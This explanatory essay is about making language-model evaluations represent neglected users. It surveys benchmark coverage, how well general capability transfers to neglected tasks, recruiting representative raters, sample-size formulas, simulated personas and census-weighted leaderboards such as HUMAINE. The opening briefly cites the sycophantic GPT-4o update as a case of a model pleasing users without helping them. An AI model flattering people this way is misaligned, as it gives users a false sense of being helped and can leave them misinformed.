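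This benchmark is still a proposal, with no prompts or scores. Its weakness is that people can feel in control without being better off. The sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that a model can please users without helping them. To guard against this, a developer could give the model to a random half of the participants and have the rest use their usual sources. A nurse could then ask everyone what they should and shouldn't do before surgery. If the participants with the model felt more confident but knew no more than the others, that should count as a failure on the benchmark.

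### From chat logs to occupations

Researchers first looked for missing tasks by comparing benchmarks with logs. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the task in each of 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to upload through a browser extension. They then compared these tasks with those in 2,911 research datasets. More than two thirds of the datasets were for answering questions or classifying text, while ShareGPT users mostly wanted the model to write something to their requirements. Requests for advice, design, planning, discussion, analysis and evaluation made up about 23% of the samples, and researchers had seldom studied these tasks as users posed them.

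Like InstructGPT's customer prompts a year earlier, that comparison helped explain why models with good scores could disappoint users. But *The Shifted and The Overlooked* took its list of tasks from the log, so the list could only include tasks that ChatGPT users already asked for. Technology was the largest subject in ShareGPT, making up about a quarter of the samples.

More recent work starts from lists of occupations. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents. Some of them, such as TravelPlanner, test the planning that researchers had overlooked in 2023. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, and the team used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 to O*NET's job families and work skills. In a check of 90 examples, its matches agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

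They found that the benchmarks concentrate on computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. It would be unfair to expect benchmarks for software to cover roofing, so the more telling comparison is with other work that people do on computers:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital (%) | Share of benchmark examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88 | 1.4 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71 | 0.7 |
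| Legal | 70 | 0.3 |

Personal care and service jobs also received little attention, as did interpersonal skills. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers prefer tasks that are easy to specify and check. They acknowledge that better programming could help with other work, but say that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields.

They measure a benchmark's breadth with

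$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories with at least one matching task}}{\text{all categories}}.$$

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of job domains and 85.4% of skills. These figures correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills, so a single matching task appears to be enough to count a whole job family as covered, which makes the percentages generous. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) instead weights coverage by employment. For each skill, it calculates what share of the employment relying on that skill is represented by the paper's tasks, so small occupations count less than large ones.

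Even when a benchmark includes an occupation, it can test only a small part of the work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives AI a score of 0.88 for economists, based on 114 test items. Those items cover two of the ten work activities it identifies as relevant to the job, so the score doesn't directly measure performance on the other eight.

### How OpenAI chose the tasks in GDPval

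No benchmark in Wang and colleagues' comparison covers more job families or skills than GDPval, which tests whether models can do paid professional work. OpenAI's paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company chose the tasks:

1. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP).
2. In each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mainly digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, were digital according to GPT-4o.
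3. It recruited people from the resulting 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work and match them to O*NET's lists.
4. At least three expert reviews followed for each of the 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them.

This is a good example of choosing tasks from outside the logs. The rules are explicit, the target is work of high economic value, and an occupation can be included even if hardly anyone in it uses ChatGPT.

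The same rules exclude unpaid work from GDPval, however many hours people spend on it, because it has no wage. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) puts the number of American caregivers at 63 million, or 24% of adults. GDPval also leaves out manual work and tasks that require personally identifiable information or communication between people. Those exclusions would rule out a question about someone's own pension and the job of getting three siblings to agree on a care rota, even if someone were paid to do it.

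GDPval's prompts also contain all the context a model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that in real life, people often have to work out what the task is first. Models did worse when OpenAI gave them less context, and a beginner who doesn't know which details to mention will write prompts more like these incomplete ones.

Later benchmarks have widened the selection. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) presents GDPWorks, whose 83 tasks add 36 occupations to GDPval's 44, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. That is at most 2.3 tasks per new occupation on average, too few to judge a model's performance in any one of them. *JobBench* (2026) selects the work that experts most want to hand over to an AI agent, rather than the work with the highest economic value. A similar rule could work for unpaid tasks, because an unpaid caregiver can also say what she would like to hand over.

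Early adopters' data may be broader than this discussion suggests. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) took agent skills, which are sets of instructions for particular jobs, from the code-sharing site GitHub and matched them to O*NET's tasks. Most contributors were technically sophisticated early adopters, yet the skills covered nearly the full range of occupations. A developer looking for occupational tasks might therefore find many in its existing community. But a programmer who writes instructions for a bookkeeping agent is guessing at what bookkeepers need.

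### Will a generally capable model handle the missing tasks anyway?

The most serious objection to searching for missing tasks is that models may improve at everything together, in which case developers could measure programming and mathematics without measuring caregiving separately. Benchmark scores partly support this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

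Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether a model's score on one benchmark can be predicted from its scores on others. He used a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations scored on all twelve benchmarks, four of which were economic, including GDPval. He hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven. This average explained 77% of the variation between models, and using three factors instead of one raised this to 81%. So a model that does well on the other benchmarks will probably do well on GDPval too.

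But predicting which models do best is different from predicting whether they do well enough. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on general benchmarks and 30%, 40% and 50% on questions about benefits. The general score predicts the benefits score perfectly, yet the best model still gets half the benefits questions wrong. Zhu's analysis can't detect this failure because he first put every benchmark on a common scale, which removes differences in difficulty.

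The prediction was also easier than it would be for an unmeasured task. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Many of the differences were between older and newer models, whereas a buyer usually chooses among models of about the same age. None of the twelve benchmarks is devoted to unpaid care or claiming benefits. Zhu notes that evaluators need some outside measure to compare with when existing benchmarks don't represent an ability.

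*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for government services. The researchers generated 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the British government's website and tested 11 models. The models rarely declined to answer, wrote at length and varied so much in accuracy that the researchers thought this undermined their usefulness. Someone claiming a benefit may have no way of telling a good answer from a bad one.

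The benchmark shows how hard it is to represent people's needs without asking them. A language model wrote the questions in the style of posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, and gave each imaginary asker an age, an education level and one of three levels of digital literacy. Real people with low digital literacy may ask different things. The researchers also generated nine questions per government web page, so subjects with more pages count for more. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) comes closer to how people actually seek help. In its benchmark, BeNYfits, the model must ask users questions to find out whether they qualify for a benefit, so users don't have to know in advance which facts matter.

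The British government also has its own chatbot, which answers only from published government guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, and that it does better on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. The government credits both its data scientists and better underlying models. This partly supports the objection, since general progress helped. But the consumer assistants presumably benefited from general progress too, and they still scored lower than a system whose makers had measured this task.

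The evidence on caregiving is mixed and mostly about older models. In *One Question, Four Voices*, Ni, Park and colleagues (2026) took 85 questions from an online forum for people who care for relatives with dementia and compared answers from other caregivers, physicians, ChatGPT and a GPT-4 system that could look up forum discussions. The two AI systems were about as informative as the physicians and more polite than the other caregivers. But their answers concentrated on advice, while the caregivers also wrote about legal and financial worries, daily care and coping with emotions. Access to the forum hardly changed how the GPT-4 system answered. Ni and colleagues measured only the text of the answers, so their results don't show which answers helped anyone.

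In a harsher test, Madad ran four models through 17 caregiving conversations, some with signs that the caregiver was in crisis. Their crisis-detection scores ranged from 11.8% to 44.8%. The model with the best overall score was not the best at detecting crises, so a general score could hide a dangerous gap. But the test is small, another language model did the scoring, and Madad works for a company that makes a caregiving product. The models also date from 2025, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

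Few other tests can fill this gap. *ADRD-Bench* (2026), a dementia benchmark, reports that existing medical benchmarks contain very few questions about daily caregiving. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026) had people rate models' replies to real caregivers' questions, but acknowledges that raters without caregiving experience may judge the replies differently from caregivers. The questions came from people who post online, so caregivers with little digital access may again be missing.

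The nearest current evidence on people who have trouble writing comes from research on non-native English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real writing requests that differed in fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but their answers reflected the prompt's vocabulary and organisation, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. This counts against the objection, because a model that can write a good letter may still not write one for someone who asks clumsily. However, non-native speakers are not the same group as people with low literacy, and *Lost in Translation* covers only writing tasks and no closed models.

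No existing test settles whether general capability is enough. To settle it, a developer would need to collect tasks from people who rarely or never use chatbots, choosing tasks that fall in the table's rows with high need and few prompts. Those people would put the tasks to current models in their own words, and someone who knows the subject would judge the results. The developer would then compare the success rates with those on well-measured tasks that take a skilled person about as long. If the rates on the new tasks were only a few points lower, the objection would be largely right, and developers could spend their money elsewhere. With 100 prompts for each of ten neglected tasks, the test would be no bigger than the invented benchmark above.

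## Recruiting a more representative sample

A developer who wants to test models on neglected tasks needs people who rarely or never use chatbots, and they seldom take part unless asked. Recruiting them means deciding how to draw the sample, which groups to count separately, which language and mode to use, whether to pay participants, who picks the topics, and which answers participants compare. The papers on two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, document these decisions well, including some that went wrong.

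For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Its rankings of 21 models from 2023 are out of date, but its design is still instructive. Each participant first completed a survey about their background, values and use of AI, and wrote instructions for how a model should behave. Participants then had about five conversations each. In every conversation, they scored up to four models' answers to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each of the 68,371 scores is linked to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can check, for example, whether people who had never used a chatbot scored the answers differently.

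Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, so even a perfect match would not have represented people who don't use it.

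### Random draws, quotas or volunteers

A probability panel invites people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, so it can reach people who would never sign up to a survey site. But it is expensive, and most people refuse. Pew's panel has a response rate of 3%.

Researchers using quota sampling recruit from people who have already signed up, and accept them until each group is full. This is faster and cheaper, but controls only the traits that have quotas. PRISM's American and British samples, of 300 people each, had quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues still found some skew when they compared the samples with recent census data. In other countries, they balanced only gender, where possible.

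Quotas can also go unfilled. Community Alignment's recruiting company could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who completed the work did not match that mix. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave aimed at the groups they had missed, then selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, which left out 39% of the raters.

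Volunteers cost the least and can supply huge numbers of labels, as visitors to compar:IA do. They are also a good source of prompts in languages that have few. But because the developer has no control over who volunteers, their data is a poor basis for claims about the public.

A developer can also combine these options by collecting most of its labels from a quota sample and asking a few hundred people from a probability panel to judge 20 of the same comparisons. If the two groups make similar choices, the cheaper quota-sample labels are probably good enough for similar questions. If they don't, the developer knows where to spend more.

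### How many people each group needs

A sample that is large enough overall can still be too small to compare its groups. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of two groups that prefer answer A. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

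people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. The last column below shows how many panel members the developer would have to screen if one of the groups makes up 5% of the panel.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Panel members to screen |
|---|---|---|
| 70% against 50% | 90 | 1,800 |
| 60% against 50% | 385 | 7,700 |
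| 55% against 50% | 1,560 | 31,200 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people, so a developer should decide early how small a difference would change its plans.

The 5% is realistic for non-users, since Zhou and colleagues found slightly fewer than that on Prolific. At that rate, finding 200 non-users would mean screening 4,000 people. At PRISM's pay of £9 an hour, a one-minute screening question costs 15p per person, so screening them all would cost £600 before fees. Among American adults, 51% never use a chatbot, so a random sample of about 400 would include about 200 non-users. The random sample is therefore cheaper if reaching each person costs less than about ten times as much as screening one on Prolific.

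Online panels are also running out of people who have never used a language model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants in September 2025, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 9,500 people to find 200 non-users. Some participants may have become users because PRISM introduced them to chatbots. If so, studying a panel's non-users leaves fewer of them for later studies.

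A study of 200 non-users and 200 users can detect differences between the groups of about 14 percentage points or more. Interviewing 800 users instead of 200 lowers that threshold to about 11 points. Lowering it much further requires more non-users.

All these figures assume one answer per person. If each person gives $m$ answers, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the answers are worth only

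$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose that everyone compares 20 pairs and $\rho$ is 0.1. Their 20 answers are worth 6.9, so 56 people per group would be enough to detect 60% against 50%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the answers are worth 1.9, and the developer needs about 200 people. This saving applies to averages over many prompts. On any single prompt, each person still has only one opinion. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, which is unusual and useful, but with ten raters an evenly divided prompt has a standard error of 16 points.

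### Which groups to choose

Dividing a sample by three age bands, two genders and three levels of education makes 18 groups, and recruiting 385 people for each would take 6,930 people. A developer can recruit enough people to report separate results for only a few groups, so it should choose those that the claim mentions, those missing from existing data, and those likely to want different answers.

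Sampling from more countries, a popular approach, may matter less than it seems to. Before they built their dataset, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 adults in the same five countries, matched to each population on age, gender, education and region. People chose between answers that reflected different values. Their preferences varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. At least for everyday requests, a developer might learn more from reaching people with little schooling in one country than from adding a sixth country.

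In PRISM, by contrast, model rankings seemed to depend on where participants lived. One model dropped seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only those in Africa were. But random samples of 100 participants also gave noisy rankings, with support spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so some of this movement may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a small group's choice of model suits the wider population. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from PRISM's American and British samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how the whole sample had rated that model. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the whole sample rated lower. For the American population as a whole, 100 men chose worse than 100 people drawn from everyone. A group of 100 white people chose, if anything,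 better for the whole population than a mixed group did, so an overall satisfaction score would have favoured the white group even though its choice left non-white people worse off.

### Language and mode

Everyone in PRISM spoke English. Community Alignment let people rate answers in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but the instructions were in English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so that managers could check them. This excluded people who knew no English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the English requirement also made it harder to recruit people with less education. Hiring checkers who read Hindi would cost money, but it would remove one reason for requiring English.

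Translation also needs judgement. For the YouGov survey, professional translators worked on the prompts, and the researchers dropped a few that made no sense in other countries, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test.

An online study is cheap and can show four long answers side by side, but it loses people who are uncomfortable with computers. Community Alignment's raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call, and they often submitted ratings late or incomplete. They made up 12% of the American raters and 4% of the Indian ones.

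A researcher can use the telephone to reach people who are never online, but four 50-word answers take well over a minute to read aloud, and few people will remember the first by the time they hear the last. Two short answers would work better. An interviewer who visits with a tablet can show longer answers and type for someone who finds typing hard. Visits cost the most, however, and people may be less frank about debts or illness with a stranger in the room. A sensible compromise is to run the study online and pay for visits only in the groups that the online version misses. The interviewer should type the person's exact words, because tidying them would remove the clumsy first messages that the developer wanted to test.

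### Pay

Pay for PRISM's 1,500 participants, who took 70 minutes on average, comes to £10.50 each, or £15,750 in total before fees. Community Alignment's recruiting company paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

Paying participants brings in people who have no interest in AI and justifies asking them for an hour of careful work and a full survey. It also attracts people who want to finish quickly. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave raters ten training tasks and mixed in attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. They removed more than 350 people for failing quality checks. Such tests are necessary, but they might also remove people who are struggling with the website. A developer should count failures by age and education, and offer help before removing anyone.

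Unpaid studies avoid rushed answers, but they attract enthusiasts and people with time to spare. For groups that are hard to recruit, raising the pay probably makes more sense than leaving the quota unfilled.

### Free or assigned topics

When people write their own prompts, the developer learns what they want, but their ratings become hard to compare. If older people score a model lower than younger people do, they might have stricter standards, or they might have asked about pensions, which the model handles badly.

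Assigned prompts solve this problem because everyone judges answers to the same question. But people may not care about the questions they are assigned, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might use other criteria to judge answers to their own questions. Whoever writes the prompts can also leave subjects out. For Community Alignment, a language model generated the assigned prompts under instructions to avoid physical and mental health, politics and several other subjects, so someone who mainly wants help with an illness would find nothing relevant among them.

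Even light guidance about what to discuss can greatly change how models rank. PRISM asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. The open conversations leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture, and the controversial ones towards abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Zephyr-7B did very well in the controversial conversations but not in the open ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on which topics the developer chose.

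Community Alignment used both kinds, and most developers should too. Raters began with assigned prompts and then moved on to their own.

### Which answers people compare

Even a perfectly representative sample of people can give misleading labels if the answers they choose between are too similar. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, and a hypothetical 40% of people would prefer a reply that mentions faith. If all four candidate answers are secular, everyone has to pick a secular one, and the labels won't reveal this disagreement however many people are recruited.

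Developers usually generate each candidate answer separately, using one or more models. If a model mentions faith 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of four answers mentions it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, the 40% who want faith mentioned have no way to show it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is with two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers collected 21 models' answers to 60 everyday prompts. In English, the models' average scores were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one that reflected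 survival values.

Their remedy changes how the model writes the candidates:

1. The developer sends the prompt to one model and asks for all the candidates in a single reply, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
2. The model writes the answers one after another, with the earlier ones in view. Once it has written a secular answer, another secular answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues' name for this is negatively correlated sampling.
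3. The developer separates the reply into individual answers. In the first turn of each conversation, Community Alignment shows three of these together with the model's ordinary answer. In later turns, all four come from the new method.
4. The rater picks the answer that suits their own taste, and the conversation continues for two to four turns in total.

With this method, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

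Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the candidate answers affect what a model can learn. They had a judge model label answers to PRISM's prompts as a person with strongly traditional values might. They trained two Llama models on these labels with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from choices without a separate reward model. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained versions beat the untrained ones on traditional values 56% and 53% of the time, where 50% means no change. With the new candidates, they won 81% and 82% of the time. The new candidates worked less well when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead of training the models. In that setup, the smaller Llama model's win rate for survival values was 43% with the new candidates and 49% with PRISM's.

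The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey's headline figure that the models' answers match only 41% of human preferences. People in the survey could also choose a Llama model's ordinary answer, and Americans did so 61% of the time. The 41% figure excludes those choices because the ordinary answer was usually secular or self-expressive, so including it would have given that side two options. Excluding them is reasonable, but it leaves few choices per person. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these two scales, so a typical American has about three counted choices per scale. On a scale from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular), someone who picked at random three times would average a third or less in 37% of cases, and two thirds or more in another 37%. Some of the apparent variety is therefore probably noise, and the models may suit more than 41% of people.

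The remedy also makes the candidate answers differ only in what the model treats as values. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two scales, and acknowledge that the evidence for other preferences is weaker. A developer who wants to know what beginners prefer should also ask the model for answers that differ in length, vocabulary and number of steps. The candidates in the Community Alignment dataset are usually equally agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in the dataset's English part, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 16.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 15.7%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The near-tie may mean that raters don't favor agreeable answers, or only that they usually had no more agreeable answer to choose.

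### People whom surveys reach badly

Some people will not complete any survey about chatbots, however well it pays. Zhou and colleagues recommend participatory design, in which people help decide what to build and how to judge it, instead of only answering the questions researchers thought to ask, as they would in a survey.

Community Alignment included a small step of this kind in its preparation. About 200 people in each of the five countries looked at sample answers online, described a better one if none suited them, and wrote their own ideal replies to four more prompts. The researchers sorted these replies by the values they expressed and used the result to choose the two scales the large survey would focus on.

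Recruiting people who avoid computers has to start offline. A developer could approach a carers' group or a library, hold three two-hour sessions with 20 people, and let them choose the tasks, write the prompts and say what a useful answer would contain. Paying participants $15 an hour, the minimum that Zhou and colleagues paid in their studies, would cost $1,800.

Twenty people are enough to discover needs but too few to estimate how common those needs are. If 10% of a group has some need, and the 20 are typical of the group, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But an estimate of the percentage who have it would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The sessions should therefore supply the questions for a larger survey.

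Recruiting a more representative sample carries a real risk of exploitation. Zhou and colleagues warn that participatory methods can reinforce existing differences in power, especially because non-adopters often belong to groups that technology has already served badly. Kirk and colleagues similarly criticize their own field because the people whose feedback makes these models successful rarely share in the profits. A company could, for example, interview someone about their sick mother, use the story as training data and never contact them again.

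To reduce this risk, developers should pay for travel and replacement care as well as time, agree with participants beforehand on who may use the material, let people withdraw it, and return to show what changed. They should ask people for information only if they intend to act on it. They should also accept that some participants will decide they don't want a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated ChatGPT to the people they interviewed, but told them about the risks of AI afterwards and did not try to change their habits.

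### Asking a model to play the missing people

All this is slow and expensive. A quicker, cheaper alternative is to tell a language model that it is, for example, a 70-year-old woman from a village and record its answers. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the effects found in 70 survey experiments on representative American samples. Wang also cites a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which still required recruiting people because its simulations drew on real people's interviews or survey answers. The simulated people reproduced the real people's responses 82–86% as consistently as the real people reproduced their own two weeks later.

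Results are much worse when the model gets only a demographic description. In a September study, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on texts that 971 people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale. They compared whole distributions, because averages can hide disagreement. For one Reddit comment, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The similarity score is

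$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{4},$$

where $d$ is the average number of steps that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other, and 4 is the largest possible value. Here two ratings move by one step and one by two, so $d$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.75.

With no description, the models matched white, college-educated raters best. Adding a description made little difference on average to instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, but it brought them closer to white people and men and took them further from women and from Asian and Black people. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where the score for Black raters fell by 0.074, which is like moving about 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction.

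Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the harm to stereotypes. Black raters found the comments slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling a model that it was Black raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model that it was a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. The pattern has exceptions, since descriptions also helped with people who had only finished high school and hurt with those who had graduate degrees. The study covers three tasks in English, with about six ratings per text, so the results for any one text come from very few people.

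Wang's study, also from September 2026, had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as if they were real respondents in 30 countries. When one model was given only each respondent's gender, age and birth year, its country averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, and the country's name alone did just as well. A full profile, which included education, income and politics, did slightly worse, at 0.44.

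Within countries, the simulated answers barely predicted individuals' real answers. The typical correlation between the two was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical model using five demographic facts. Even for country averages, simply averaging a country's neighbours gave about a third of the language model's error. When the response scale showed only numbers, the language model ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. Labelling the endpoints in words largely fixed this.

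*PRISM-X* comes closest to the task of rating chatbots. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's background, values and written preferences, and had it rank the same four models as the participants. Across all participants, its ranking nearly matched theirs. But it picked a person's favourite only 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

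Newer models may do better, since Wang's had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But to find out whether a new model can stand in for a group, a developer still has to recruit some real members of that group and compare the model with them.

Simulated people are still useful for finding confusing questions before real people see them, but they are a bad basis for deciding how many people to recruit. In Wang's study, simulated answers varied only about 60% as much as real ones. The required sample grows with the square of that variation, so a developer who relied on the simulated answers would recruit about 36% of the people it needed.

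## Weighting answers to match a population

Even careful recruitment, as in Community Alignment, rarely produces the planned mix of people. Developers can correct for this afterwards by post-stratification, which weights each group's result by that group's share of the target population.

Suppose that 1,000 people each compare models A and B once, everyone picks a winner, and too many of the participants are young (all the numbers are invented):

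| Age group | Share of sample (%) | Share of population (%) | Prefer A (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 35–54 | 30 | 33 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 55 and over | 10 | 37 | 40 | 3.7 |

The raw result is 0.60 × 60% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.10 × 40% = 55%, so A seems to have a clear lead. If we use the population's shares instead of the sample's, the result is 0.30 × 60% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.37 × 40% = 49.3%.

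Giving each person a weight has the same effect. The weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so each older participant counts as 3.7 people and each young one as half a person.

### What weighting costs

After weighting, 100 older people determine 37% of the result, and the luck of who those 100 happened to be matters much more than before. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, devised a formula for the loss. If person $i$ has weight $w_i$, the effective sample size is

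$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example the weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 600 × 0.25 + 300 × 1.21 + 100 × 13.69 = 1,882. The effective sample size is 1,000²/1,882, or 531, so the 1,000 weighted answers are about as precise as 531 answers from a simple random sample.

The margin of error grows from 3.1 points to about 4.3 (chance alone would put a result further than this from the truth one time in 20). This gives the weighted result a range of about 45% to 54%. A no longer leads, but B isn't clearly ahead either.

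*balance* (2023), a paper on weighting software, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. In the example they are related, because people with the largest weights like A least. The approximation is still good here, since adding up the sampling error group by group gives a margin of 4.2 points.

That calculation also shows that money for further recruitment is better spent on older people than on young people. The 100 older people already sampled account for 72% of the variance (the squared standard error). Recruiting another 100 of them would cut the margin from 4.2 points to 3.3, while another 100 young people would leave it at 4.2.

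Some analysts cap large weights instead. With a cap of 2, the effective sample size rises to about 755, but A's share becomes 51.2%, because older people are underrepresented again. A developer who caps weights should publish the result with and without the cap.

Weighting reduces the precision of high-quality surveys too. Gottfried and colleagues give a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for their 5,119 respondents. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.4 points, so their survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 3,750 people.

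### HUMAINE, a leaderboard weighted to the census

The most thorough use of these methods on chatbots is HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, the company that also supplied participants for PRISM. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) presented it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples are better than volunteer ones.

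Researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They drew a stratified sample from 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group. One person could belong to several groups, such as Americans under 35 and Hispanic Americans.

Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, participants picked the better model or declared a tie on each of five questions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner. A language model screened for careless messages, and the researchers removed people who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

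The topics were more ordinary than those in Chatbot Arena. About 72% of conversations were requests for information. Requests for technical help made up 2.4%, far below the share of mathematics and coding in Chatbot Arena.

### How the HUMAINE model works

A separate table of wins for each group would be very noisy. With 28 models there are 378 possible pairs, so a single group has only five to seven comparisons per pair on average. Petrova and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to all the answers together. For a given rater, A's advantage over B is

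$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_A - u_B).$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's baseline skill, and $u$ is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. An adjustment is positive if the group likes the model more than other groups do. Dividing by the square root of 3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment.

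The advantage then gives the probability of each outcome:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a term for ties, $\nu$, which has its own value for each of the five questions. Two equally good models tie 10% of the time when $\nu$ is 0.22 and 65% of the time when it is 3.7.

Suppose A's baseline skill is 0.2 higher than B's, and A's age adjustments are +0.4 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle one and −0.4 for the oldest. Every other adjustment is zero, and $\nu$ is 0.22. Then A wins 64% of comparisons by the youngest raters and loses 27%. Among the oldest raters, $\eta$ is 0.2 − 0.4/√3, or about −0.03, so A wins 44% and loses 46%.

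The researchers use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, to keep small groups from getting extreme adjustments. A simple version adds a fixed number of imaginary average answers to each group. If the overall preference for A is 50% and each group gets 80 imaginary answers, a group of 20 people who prefer A 70% of the time gets an estimate of 54%, while a group of 2,000 with the same preference gets 69%.

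HUMAINE starts by assuming that differences between age, ethnic and political groups are all small. It then estimates from the data how much to adjust for each of the three traits separately. The age adjustments, for example, can be large if age groups differ a lot across many models, but they shrink towards zero if the groups hardly differ.

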